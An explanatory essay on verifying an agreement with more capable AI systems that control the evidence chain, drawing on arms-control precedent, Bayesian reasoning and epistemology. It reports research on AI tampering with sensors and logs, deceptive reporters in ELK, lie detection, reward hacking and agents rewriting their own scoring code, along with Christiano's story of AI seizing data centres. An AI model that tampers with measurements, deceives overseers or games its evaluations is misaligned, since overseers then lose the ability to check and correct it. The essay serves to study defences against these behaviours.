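# Verifying an Agreement When the Evidence Comes from the Party Being Checked

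## What does it mean for evidence of compliance to pass through the other party?

Verification is the part of an agreement that lets one side find out whether the other is keeping it. *Verification*, an entry in the United Nations thesaurus, applies the word to any measure for determining whether the parties to an international agreement comply with it. States verify arms treaties by inspection, nuclear agencies compare declared stocks of uranium with what they measure, and auditors compare a company's accounts with its invoices. The side that checks is the verifier, and the side it checks is the counterparty. A verifier nearly always depends on the counterparty, which owns the site, keeps the records and controls access. Usually the verifier also brings something of its own, such as an instrument or a trained inspector. In an agreement with AI systems more capable than they are, humans could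 lack even that if the AI systems also ran the sensors, the networks, the archives and the science needed to make sense of the evidence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, is a precedent for limiting what a factory may build. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, was still assembling. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, but the second stage measured 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. Harahan (1993) describes how the negotiators dealt with this in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, in the chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock, though they could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure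 and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and look inside its open canister. Although the Soviet Union owned the plant and the railway, the Americans ran the scanner and read its images themselves. The monitoring lasted until 31 May 2001, according to *Making the World Safer*, a publication of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

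### One drone, followed along the chain

Suppose AI systems run the factories and have agreed with human governments that a certain plant may assemble cargo drones with a wingspan of no more than two metres. One night a drone with a four-metre wingspan leaves by the east gate. An official can come to believe this only through an evidence chain, the steps from an event to a belief about it: sensing, recording, transmission, interpretation and judgment.

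A scanner at the gate measures the wing. A counterparty that built the scanner can make it record a four-metre wing as two metres long. One that only knows where the scanner is can send the wing out in halves, or by another exit, without tampering with the scanner. The reading then goes into a log, and whoever controls the log can delete the entry, or change it months later when an inquiry begins. A network carries the log to the official, and whoever runs the network can withhold the file or deliver yesterday's again.

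Suppose the file arrives intact and shows a shadow four metres long. The official still has to know what casts it. If the counterparty's software labels the object a roof beam, or if only the counterparty has the engineering knowledge to identify it, the official can draw a false conclusion from genuine data. Even when a person makes the judgment, the counterparty can influence it by writing the briefing or by choosing which few of the day's ten thousand readings that person sees.

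The counterparty can control what the verifier learns by capturing a single link in the chain of evidence, if no evidence goes around that link. An accurate scanner doesn't help an official who learns its readings only from a falsified log. A channel, meaning a source of evidence, is captured if the counterparty can set its output as it likes, and independent if it cannot set the output. Many channels fall in between. For example, a counterparty that can jam a camera but not forge its picture can interfere only by leaving a gap in the film, which the verifier can notice. In the extreme case, total deception, the counterparty stages everything the verifier sees.

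### What an "all clear" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the damage. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a report on whether the counterparty has kept or broken the agreement:

Pr(kept | report) / Pr(broken | report) = (Pr(report | kept) / Pr(report | broken)) × (Pr(kept) / Pr(broken))

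Lecture slides from the University of Washington derive this by writing the rule for the claim and for its denial, then dividing the first by the second, which cancels the overall probability of the report. The left side is the odds after the report, and the last term is the odds before it. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the agreement is kept divided by its probability if the agreement is broken.

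An official starts out 75 per cent confident that the plant is complying, which is odds of 3 to 1. An independent scanner gives a monthly "all clear" with probability 0.98 if the plant complies and 0.07 if it does not. One "all clear" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 14, which raises the odds to 42 to 1 and the official's confidence to nearly 98 per cent. If the counterparty takes control of the scanner and sends the "all clear" with probability 0.98 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the official should remain 75 per cent confident. A year of such reports would not change this, since the counterparty can send the same reports whether it complies or not.

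How often the inspected party reports good news makes no difference, because a careful cheat might report small faults as often as an honest plant would. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a paper on how laypeople can judge rival specialists, describes a parallel case. A speaker who is as likely to echo another's claim when it is false as when it is true adds nothing to the evidence, whether he echoes it always or only 40 per cent of the time.

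It would be a mistake to read a ratio of 1 as a sign of cheating. The official's confidence stays at 75 per cent; it does not fall. The ratio is also exactly 1 only if a counterparty in breach *would* send the "all clear", which is a stronger condition than being able to. Suppose a complying plant always sends it, and the official thinks there is one chance in five that a plant in breach would own up. The ratio is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, and confidence creeps from 75 to about 79 per cent. But all of that gain comes from the official's opinion of the counterparty's candour. The scanner contributes none of it. (An admission of breach would be another matter: a party that could have sent good news and sent bad news instead has given strong evidence.)

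### Relying on someone who knows more

Much of what people know depends on their opinions of other people's candour and competence, so the official's position is not unusual. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) named this position and defined it as one in which B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B may never have investigated the claim, may lack the ability to do so, and may not even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief can still be rational, even though B's reasons are about A and are not evidence for the claim itself.

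His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that showed the particles it was looking for. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. If B insisted on checking everything first-hand, B would have cruder beliefs and fewer true ones. Asking a second expert about the first would not make B independent either, because it only adds a link to a chain that must still end with someone who holds the evidence.

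An official who asks an AI system to identify a four-metre shadow is in B's position. Hardwig argues that laypeople should normally defer to experts, but he accepts that a layperson may rationally refuse when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter much more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, because experts can detect a colleague's bias by testing the colleague's arguments, while a layperson has only the expert's word. In an agreement with a more capable AI, the expert always has an interest in the answer and the verifier is always the layperson, so Hardwig's exception always applies.

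Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much support a speaker's word needs before a hearer may believe it. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that testimony has no warrant of its own. The hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is some reason against it, much as people trust their eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes problems with both views. Reductionism seems too demanding, since a three-year-old has not confirmed enough of what parents say to have grounds for trusting them, and a traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger.

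Anti-reductionism seems to allow too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes Jennifer Lackey's case of an alien who drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet. The reader has no evidence against the diary, but Lackey thinks it would be gullible to simply believe it, because the reader also has no reason to suppose that it is really in English or that it is not ironic. Defenders of the presumption reply that they don't share her intuition. A powerful AI is more like the alien than the stranger giving directions, because humans have little experience of what it would say when it had something to hide.

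The two camps nevertheless give a verifier much the same advice. The reductionist wants grounds that do not come from the counterparty, and a verifier with only captured channels has none. The anti-reductionist's presumption lapses when the hearer has a special reason for doubt, and an earlier edition of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that self-serving assertions can provide one. A party's claim that it is keeping the agreement is clearly self-serving. An anti-reductionist could reply that a stake is weak grounds for doubt, since most parties with a stake tell the truth most of the time. That may be so, but the reply relies on the known record of such parties, which is the kind of evidence the reductionist wants.

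Some philosophers hold that testimony needs more support than perception because speakers, unlike physical surroundings, can lie. Others answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people can also deceive the eye by planting fake objects. This is a good answer when the counterparty made the scanner, because relying on its reading then means taking the counterparty's word.

### When the expert has a stake

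Goldman cites figures that show how a stake in the result can affect reports from qualified people. Among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. As a rough calculation, if 38 in every 100 drugs in the company studies also deserved an unfavourable conclusion, at least 33 of those 38 did not get one. A poor drug would then avoid an unfavourable conclusion at least 87 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a company study without one could not exceed about 1.15. The true ratio may well be higher, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already have reason to think good. But favourable reports from a source that almost never reports unfavourable results are weak evidence, unless there were hardly any unfavourable results to report.

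Readers can see the gap between 38 and 5 per cent because others besides the companies also paid for studies. If the companies had sponsored every study, readers would have seen 5 per cent unfavourable conclusions and had nothing to compare that figure with. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) calls it "strategic expertise" when experts' interests may not align with those of the people relying on them. He asks whether the layperson's position is hopeless when this is true of every available expert, which he suspects is often the case.

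A track record might help, and Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a novice can get. He explains that novices can score one because some claims they can't judge now become easy to check later. Few people today can tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there can see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such claims earns trust on claims that novices still can't check. The factory's AI could build up a record on delivery dates, costs and breakdowns. But it would also know which of its claims humans will later be able to check. A cheating AI would take care to be accurate about those, so its accuracy there is weak evidence for its claim that no large drones left the plant. Using the AI's own later reports to score the uncheckable claims would be bootstrapping, which means judging a source reliable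 on its own say-so.

### A world in which nobody is seen to die

The party being checked can end up controlling the evidence chain without anyone planning it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training models from human feedback, wrote a short story in which humans hand over the chain one part at a time, each time for a good reason.

Machine-learning systems first run factories, warehouses and construction, then design and finance the factories. People can follow what is going on for a while, but the designs and investments become too complicated to assess. People then judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid, products sell, and cities survive in war games. In one early scandal, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report without the revenue to support it. In another, the defending drones in a war game let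 the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything looks fine from outside.

People sensibly penalise the systems for any fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. When drones that nobody can trace start to threaten cities, new rules and more surveillance make their owners accountable. People know that the cities are safe, but they do not understand how the rules work. States also sign treaties against the worst abuses. People conclude that the treaties more or less work because they can tell that nobody is dying, but they cannot tell what the treaties actually do.

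By this time machines have built most of the sensors and the communications network, so humans can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine. They can still go in and take the factory apart, but they cannot interpret the components they find. Some AI auditors always report that all is well. Others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. Each kind of report is equally likely whether or not there is a problem, so neither is evidence. In the end the machines break into or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with perfect news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

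Christiano offered this as a story rather than a forecast. In it, making AI systems pursue what people want is somewhat harder than he expected, society copes more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales. A reader later asked why some inspector AI would not earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that it would if it could make humans understand the danger. The story requires plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, which he named as one of the big ways it was gloomier than his default view. He also expected people to have much more time to solve such problems than his characters get.

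The story is weak evidence about what will happen, and its AI systems are not a single party to a single agreement, but the order of events is useful. Humans lose the ability to interpret the sensors' readings before they lose the sensors, and they cannot check any safeguard they add after that point. Could they have kept some sources of evidence that the machines could not control, and the skill to read them? If not, would there have been any point in checking?

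## Could everything the verifier sees be staged?

Philosophers have an old argument that no amount of checking could rule this out. In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes supposed that a demon of great power and cunning was bent on deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and his own body were illusions. The best-known modern version is in Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A scientist has put a person's brain in a vat of nutrients and connected its nerve endings to a computer, which gives it the experience of an ordinary life. The sceptical argument needs two premises:

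1. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.
2. If you do not know that, you do not know that you have hands.

It follows that you do not know you have hands, and the same reasoning works for almost any other fact about the world. The first premise rests on the idea that life in the vat would feel exactly like life outside it. The second rests on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that another follows from it, can also know the other. Having hands rules out being a bodiless brain, so a person who knew they had hands could work out that they were not a brain in a vat.

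A similar argument applies to an official at the drone plant, who does not know whether the counterparty faked the gate scan and so does not know whether a four-metre drone left. But the counterparty's deception covers only one or a few facts, while the demon's covers everything a person believes about the outside world. The plant, the gate and the official's hands are still real.

In both cases the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence doesn't change the probability you started with. This does little harm with the demon, because few people start out giving him even one chance in a million. But the official started out thinking there was one chance in four that the plant was cheating, and the evidence can't lower or raise that estimate.

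### The replies, tried on a deceiver who exists

G. E. Moore answered the sceptic in 1939 by holding up his hands. Here was one hand and here was another, he argued, so external things existed. He also thought he was more certain of such plain facts than of any philosophical premise against them. That is a fair answer to a deceiving demon nobody has reason to believe in. An official can't use it, because "no large drone left, so the scan is genuine" starts from the claim in dispute. Someone who is 75 per cent confident of that claim also lacks the certainty that Moore's argument needs.

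Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), accepted the sceptic's first premise and rejected the second. He argued that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the fact, meaning that they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Most people know that they have hands, because they would notice if they lost them in an accident, but nobody knows that they are not in a vat, because people in vats would not notice, and so closure fails.

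People can pass Nozick's test for knowing that they have hands because the likeliest way to lack hands has nothing to do with being a brain in a vat. But the likeliest way for a four-metre drone to leave the plant is with a false scan to cover it. If one had left last night, an official who relied on a captured scanner would still believe that none had. By Nozick's test, the official does not know that no drone left, even if none did. Fred Dretske, who had rejected closure in 1970, thought that a zoo visitor can know that the animals in a pen are zebras without knowing that they are not mules with painted stripes. That seems right about most zoos, but wrong about one that has a contract to show zebras, has none, and has the paint to fake them.

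Contextualists hold that the standard for "knowing" depends on the conversation. In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), David Lewis argues that a person knows something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those the speakers may properly ignore. People at breakfast may ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving them, so they know the milk is in the fridge, but people discussing the demon in a philosophy seminar can't ignore it. Inspectors meet to discuss cheating, so they can't properly ignore that possibility either. Lewis also held that nobody may properly ignore a possibility that deserves a good deal of credence, which includes one with a one-in-four chance of being true.

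Putnam replied that a brain that has always been in a vat has had no contact with real vats, so its word "vat" can't refer to them. At most it refers to something in the computer's images, and the brain is not inside one of those. So the thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever thinks it. Critics soon pointed out that this argument doesn't apply to a person whose brain was put in a vat last night, after a lifetime of talking about real vats. The official is in that position, having learned the words "drone" and "wing" from real drones with real wings. The official's thought that no four-metre wing went through the gate is therefore about real wings and can be false.

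David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), argues that a person who has spent a whole life in a simulation isn't deceived about much, because the tables in that world are real tables made of computation. He accepts that the argument doesn't cover someone who entered the simulation recently. It is also little help with a forged log, because even if a two-metre wing exists in the data, the agreement limits the wings of the drones that fly.

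Each of these replies depends on the deception being remote, total, or lifelong, but one scan faked by a treaty partner is none of these.

### What it costs to fake one fact

Unlike a demon, a real deceiver also needs materials, accomplices and time. A counterparty that wants to hide a four-metre drone must alter the scan and also deal with the weight on the road scales, the aluminium the plant bought, the electricity it used, the hangar, and anyone who sees the drone fly. The fakes must all agree with one another for as long as anyone might look back. If several factories or AI systems are involved, they must keep to the same story. The deceiver must also know what the verifier can see. The more the verifier can see independently, the closer hiding even one drone comes to requiring a global deception.

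Even a small chance of noticing staged evidence makes a clean record some evidence of honesty. Suppose a staged month leaves an inconsistency that the official can notice one time in ten, and an honest month never does. A clean month then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in favour of honesty. Over twelve clean months the ratios multiply to about 3.5, which raises the official's confidence that the counterparty is honest from 75 per cent to 91 per cent. That is probably too generous, since a cheat who gets through the first month has a method that works and is less likely to make a mistake in the second. The gain also depends entirely on the official being able to notice the inconsistency. If the counterparty also runs the road scales, the electricity meters and the cameras that watch the sky, it can fix its mistakes before anyone else sees them.

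### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has turned the problem of staged evidence into a question about training AI systems. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow most of what the machinery does. The AI therefore includes a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People say which forecasts look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to them.

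A plan can produce a good-looking forecast by keeping the diamond safe, or by letting a thief take it and making the camera show a diamond anyway. The second can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the search picks whatever looks good on camera. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and in that sense it has latent knowledge that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the predictor to report such information.

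The obvious response is to add more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat it. They also see danger in a world where people keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own guard.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes questioning the predictor itself by adding a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". People could train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two different reporters would pass this training: a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has calculated, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. They give identical answers on the easy cases, but when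 the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

The factory's AI in the discussion of track records had a motive to be accurate only about things humans could check. A human simulator shows much the same pattern of accuracy without having any motive.

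Christiano and colleagues then try to find training cases that would separate the two reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then supply the answers, knowing what really happened. But a reporter might still pass by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science so that they understood more tricks, but a network might learn facts during training faster than anyone could explain them. People could even adopt the most predictive model of the world that a computer could find, but that model might contain nothing they recognised as a diamond.

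All of this assumes that people can train the predictor and look inside it. A counterparty need not allow either.

### Hidden sensors, imaginary sensors and new experiments

Other researchers suggested catching the tampering from outside. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each suggestion could fail.

Suppose people install extra sensors, never ask the AI to predict them, and show the readings only to the human judges. A plan that fools the known camera might not fool a hidden microphone. But the AI may notice the microphone, or infer that it exists from what people have done before. A human simulator can then predict the readings from all the sensors and report what a person would conclude from them. It doesn't need to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can guess what a sensor would pick up and report what a person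 who saw that would conclude.

People could also place sensors at random, train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then use it to predict the readings of thousands of sensors they never built. But every description in its training came with a real sensor. If the model can detect which sensors exist, it may treat the description of a missing one as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its answer could then be almost anything. Even a truthful answer might not help, because if the AI would have found and corrupted the sensor, the corrupted reading is the correct prediction. Some deceptions might also defeat every possible sensor. For example, tiny machines could replace the objects in the room with replicas. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

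The third suggestion is to investigate afterwards. A second AI might teach people to build an X-ray machine, which would show that the room was empty. But the tampering could extend to whatever records the result, or to the people and tools that carry out the experiment. Even an AI that needs the sensors for its own work could ruin them, because it could hide the information it needs inside an innocent-looking video or build itself other tools.

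An experiment can also do the tampering itself. If an AI can design a procedure that makes any room look suspicious, a suspicious result isn't evidence of fraud. Looking for short experiments with alarming results might help, because exposing a real fraud may take fewer steps than inventing one. The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical AI whose most elaborate frauds would pass this test. The AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that can be undone, and so exposed, in *N* steps. A 200-step fraud takes 10 steps to expose, and inventing one takes at least 100, so the test catches it. But a 2,100-step fraud takes 200 steps to expose. People could make an honest room look suspicious in fewer steps than that, so the test would have to ignore experiments that long and would miss the fraud.

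The post claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how probable they are, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a safeguard. That is a reasonable rule for people who want a method that works however capable AI becomes. But a verifier who must decide whether to rely on an agreement next year needs probabilities, and the counterexamples require very different abilities. An ordinary fraudster might deduce a hidden camera from an invoice, but nobody has built machines that can fake an egg from the inside. The post gives a reason to keep hidden sensors out of any record the counterparty can read, and to expect less of them as the counterparty gets better at guessing, but it isn't evidence that they are useless.

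The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been fairly hopeful about physical sensors. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* calls it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. It would be enough for people to search the records of a particular plan for anything odd that the AI could have avoided, and to reject the plan if they found it, so they would not need a sensor that reliably detected plots.

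The essay still gives two reasons for fear. First, a sensor reading is ultimately whatever gets into a dataset in some data centre, so machines that seized the data centre could erase the evidence, much as they do at the end of Christiano's story. Second, a world would be very unstable if the most capable AI systems all "want" to corrupt the sensors and only the balance of physical power prevents them.

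### The measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experimental test, though it was small by today's standards. It used four sets of text examples, in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they are sometimes all positive when the true answer is negative. A method may learn from all the measurements, but it never sees the true answers for the untrusted examples. It must then tell which all-positive results are real and which are fake. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

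One set turns the vault into a short computer program, in which a list holds a diamond. Lines of code representing a robber and a protector change the list, and three checks test for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one fake case, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Another set consists of stories in which an AI must reach a profit target, and an auditor consults the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions. In some of the stories, the AI forges the website. A third set asks whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The last set is about properties of rewritten text, and even its creators call it convoluted.

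The most useful method relied on tampering that fooled only some of the checks. If two checks pass and the third fails, something has probably interfered, so Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to separate such mixed results from trusted cases. They then tested it on cases where every check passed. It did best on the stories and the rewritten text, but fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers. Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On program correctness, the baselines beat the more complex methods, and no method came close to the classifier trained on the true answers.

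The results modestly support the idea that a model's internal states hold evidence of tampering that the measurements lack. The models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers arranged the discrepancies themselves, so no AI had chosen to tamper with anything. In two of the four sets, failed tampering left no strong evidence, which made the task less like detecting real fraud.

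### Work since 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has hoped to detect tampering without having to ask about it. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding out why the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera, then checking whether the same explanation holds in a new case. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a robber swaps in a perfect copy of the diamond between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but that explanation no longer holds.

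This could fail if the predictor cannot tell the two reasons apart. The essay that was hopeful about sensors illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, pick a smaller number *a* and check whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, for every choice of *a*. A computer with only this test could not tell 561 from a prime, so asking it to be honest wouldn't help. A predictor might likewise be unable to tell a safe diamond from a faked one. Better tests for primes exist, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no clear example of two mechanisms that no efficient test could separate. ARC still put only about a 20 per cent chance on a general result strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

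Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned someone like "Bob". The detectors' only labelled examples were easy Alice cases, and they had to flag Bob cases among harder questions. The same method averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, where 0.5 is guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection also got harder on most tasks when the researchers replaced the two names with 32, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly been responding to the absence of the word "Alice".

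Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks there is very likely a good explanation for whatever a neural network does, but he puts the chance that finding it is not much harder than training the network at less than 50 per cent.

Other researchers have studied whether a model is lying. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) released models that know something, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny it when asked. They intended the models as a public test for methods of extracting secrets. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found that many such models may not be lying, because there is little evidence that they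 believe the opposite of what they say. A model might have learned to recite a denial without having any belief about whether it is true.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one of them writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, and it uses the feminine forms. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Three detectors that do not read the reasoning were scored by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Their typical scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on models simply told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models with trained-in lies. At 0.50, a verdict of "not lying" has a likelihood ratio of 1. At 0.65, if the detector errs equally often in both directions, the ratio is about 1.9, which would raise the official's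 estimate from 75 to about 85 per cent.

An AI judge that did read the reasoning scored 0.82. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. Testing a lie detector on a model requires some other way of finding out what the model believes, and this circularity may be hard to escape. None of the models had been trained to evade the detectors, but a counterparty with access to the detectors could train its model to do so. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

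Two other results from 2026 are slightly more encouraging. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that internal signals often reveal when a model is gaming its training objective, even when its visible output looks harmless. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) approached ELK through training. They told a model during training how gullible its evaluator was, then used it with a label describing an evaluator who was not gullible at all. On simple sums, the model's average rate of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 48 to 22 per cent, although three of the nine training runs failed to improve. Covering up a theft is very different from agreeing that 3 + 4 is 8, and a human simulator could pass this test by imitating a less gullible human.

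The clearest change since 2023 is that researchers no longer have to write the tampering themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines AI agents that improve by rewriting their own software, including the parts that score and record their results. In one illustration, two lines in a mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. An AI auditor reviewed published runs of five such systems and flagged tampering in 18 to 85 per cent of iterations, depending on the system.

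Those figures are rough. When Wang and colleagues tested the same auditor by planting tampering in other code, it missed about a quarter of the cases and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless edits. Their definition also ignores intent, so it covers careless edits that make a score meaningless as well as deliberate ones. Still, the auditor could compare versions of the code because the people who ran these systems had kept and published a record of the changes. An agent that also controlled that record could have removed the signs of tampering from it.

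## Can a source be checked by its own reports, and do more sources help?

A year of clean gate logs is not a good reason to trust the scanner that produced them. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with a story about a driver called Roxanne. Her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, has her do this for ten days, after which the gauge has a perfect record and she decides that it is reliable.

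Roxanne has never looked in the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Her eyesight, her gauge and her generalising from many cases are all reliable, so every step is justified under reliabilism. Yet she doesn't seem to have learned anything about the gauge.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble affects many theories besides reliabilism. These theories allow what he called basic knowledge, which is knowledge a source can provide before anyone knows that the source is reliable. People could then use the source's own output to work out that it is reliable, which seems far too easy. This is the problem of easy knowledge. Cohen also stated the principle that a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable, which rules out basic knowledge.

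A checker can also go wrong by asking a source whether it is reliable. Barnett imagines a visitor to an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. All the knights and knaves would say yes, as would half of the fools. If the three types are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight therefore rises from 33 to 40 per cent, but so does the chance that he is a knave. The chance that his next answer will be correct stays at 50 per cent.

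### What a clean log is worth

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett thinks she goes wrong on the first day. He argues that nobody is justified in trusting a source on any subject, including its own reliability, without prior reason to think it reliable. If he is right, a year of clean logs is worthless because there was no reason to trust any single night's log.

That view makes it hard to establish that any source is reliable. To know that a source is reliable, you must know that some of its reports are true. Finding that out takes another source, which must also be checked, and so on until you run out of sources or return to one you have already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this difficulty, known as the problem of the criterion, to the ancient sceptics. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* concludes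 that only the three options in its title remain, all of them unattractive. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that philosophers who deny basic knowledge make knowing too intellectual.

An inspector can meet this requirement more easily than a philosopher can, because the inspector doubts only the log and can end the regress by inspecting the drone and measuring it with a tape measure. But this works only as long as the tape measure and the access to the drone don't also depend on the counterparty.

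Other philosophers let Roxanne believe what the gauge reads but not use those beliefs as evidence that it is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg blames the circularity of her reasoning. If the readings alone don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable, then adding conclusions about fuel drawn from those readings can't make it probable either. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that banning all such reasoning goes too far, and that modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's inference.

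The official doesn't need to wait for this dispute to be settled. Roxanne doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable, whereas the official thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the plant is cheating and would falsify the log to hide it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a serious doubt about a source undermines whatever you believe on its word. Those beliefs therefore can't remove the doubt.

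Crispin Wright offers a possible solution. He holds that people are entitled to rely on sources such as perception without evidence, because otherwise they could not inquire into anything. A gate log isn't indispensable in this way today, though it could become more so if people came to depend on machines for every measurement. But critics point out that Wright has shown only that trusting such sources is sensible in practice, and that having no alternative to a source doesn't make its reports more likely to be true.

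Another defence appeals to coherence. *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019) argues that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable can harmlessly support each other at the same time. That may be right about eyesight, but an archive whose records all support each other could still be forged, because a competent forger would try to make the records agree.

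Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* offers the diagnosis that best fits the log. A king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. To find out whether it is true, he orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false, so the king knows he will hear nothing against the rumour that evening. Even if the rumour and every story are true, it would be absurd for the king to think he had confirmed the rumour.

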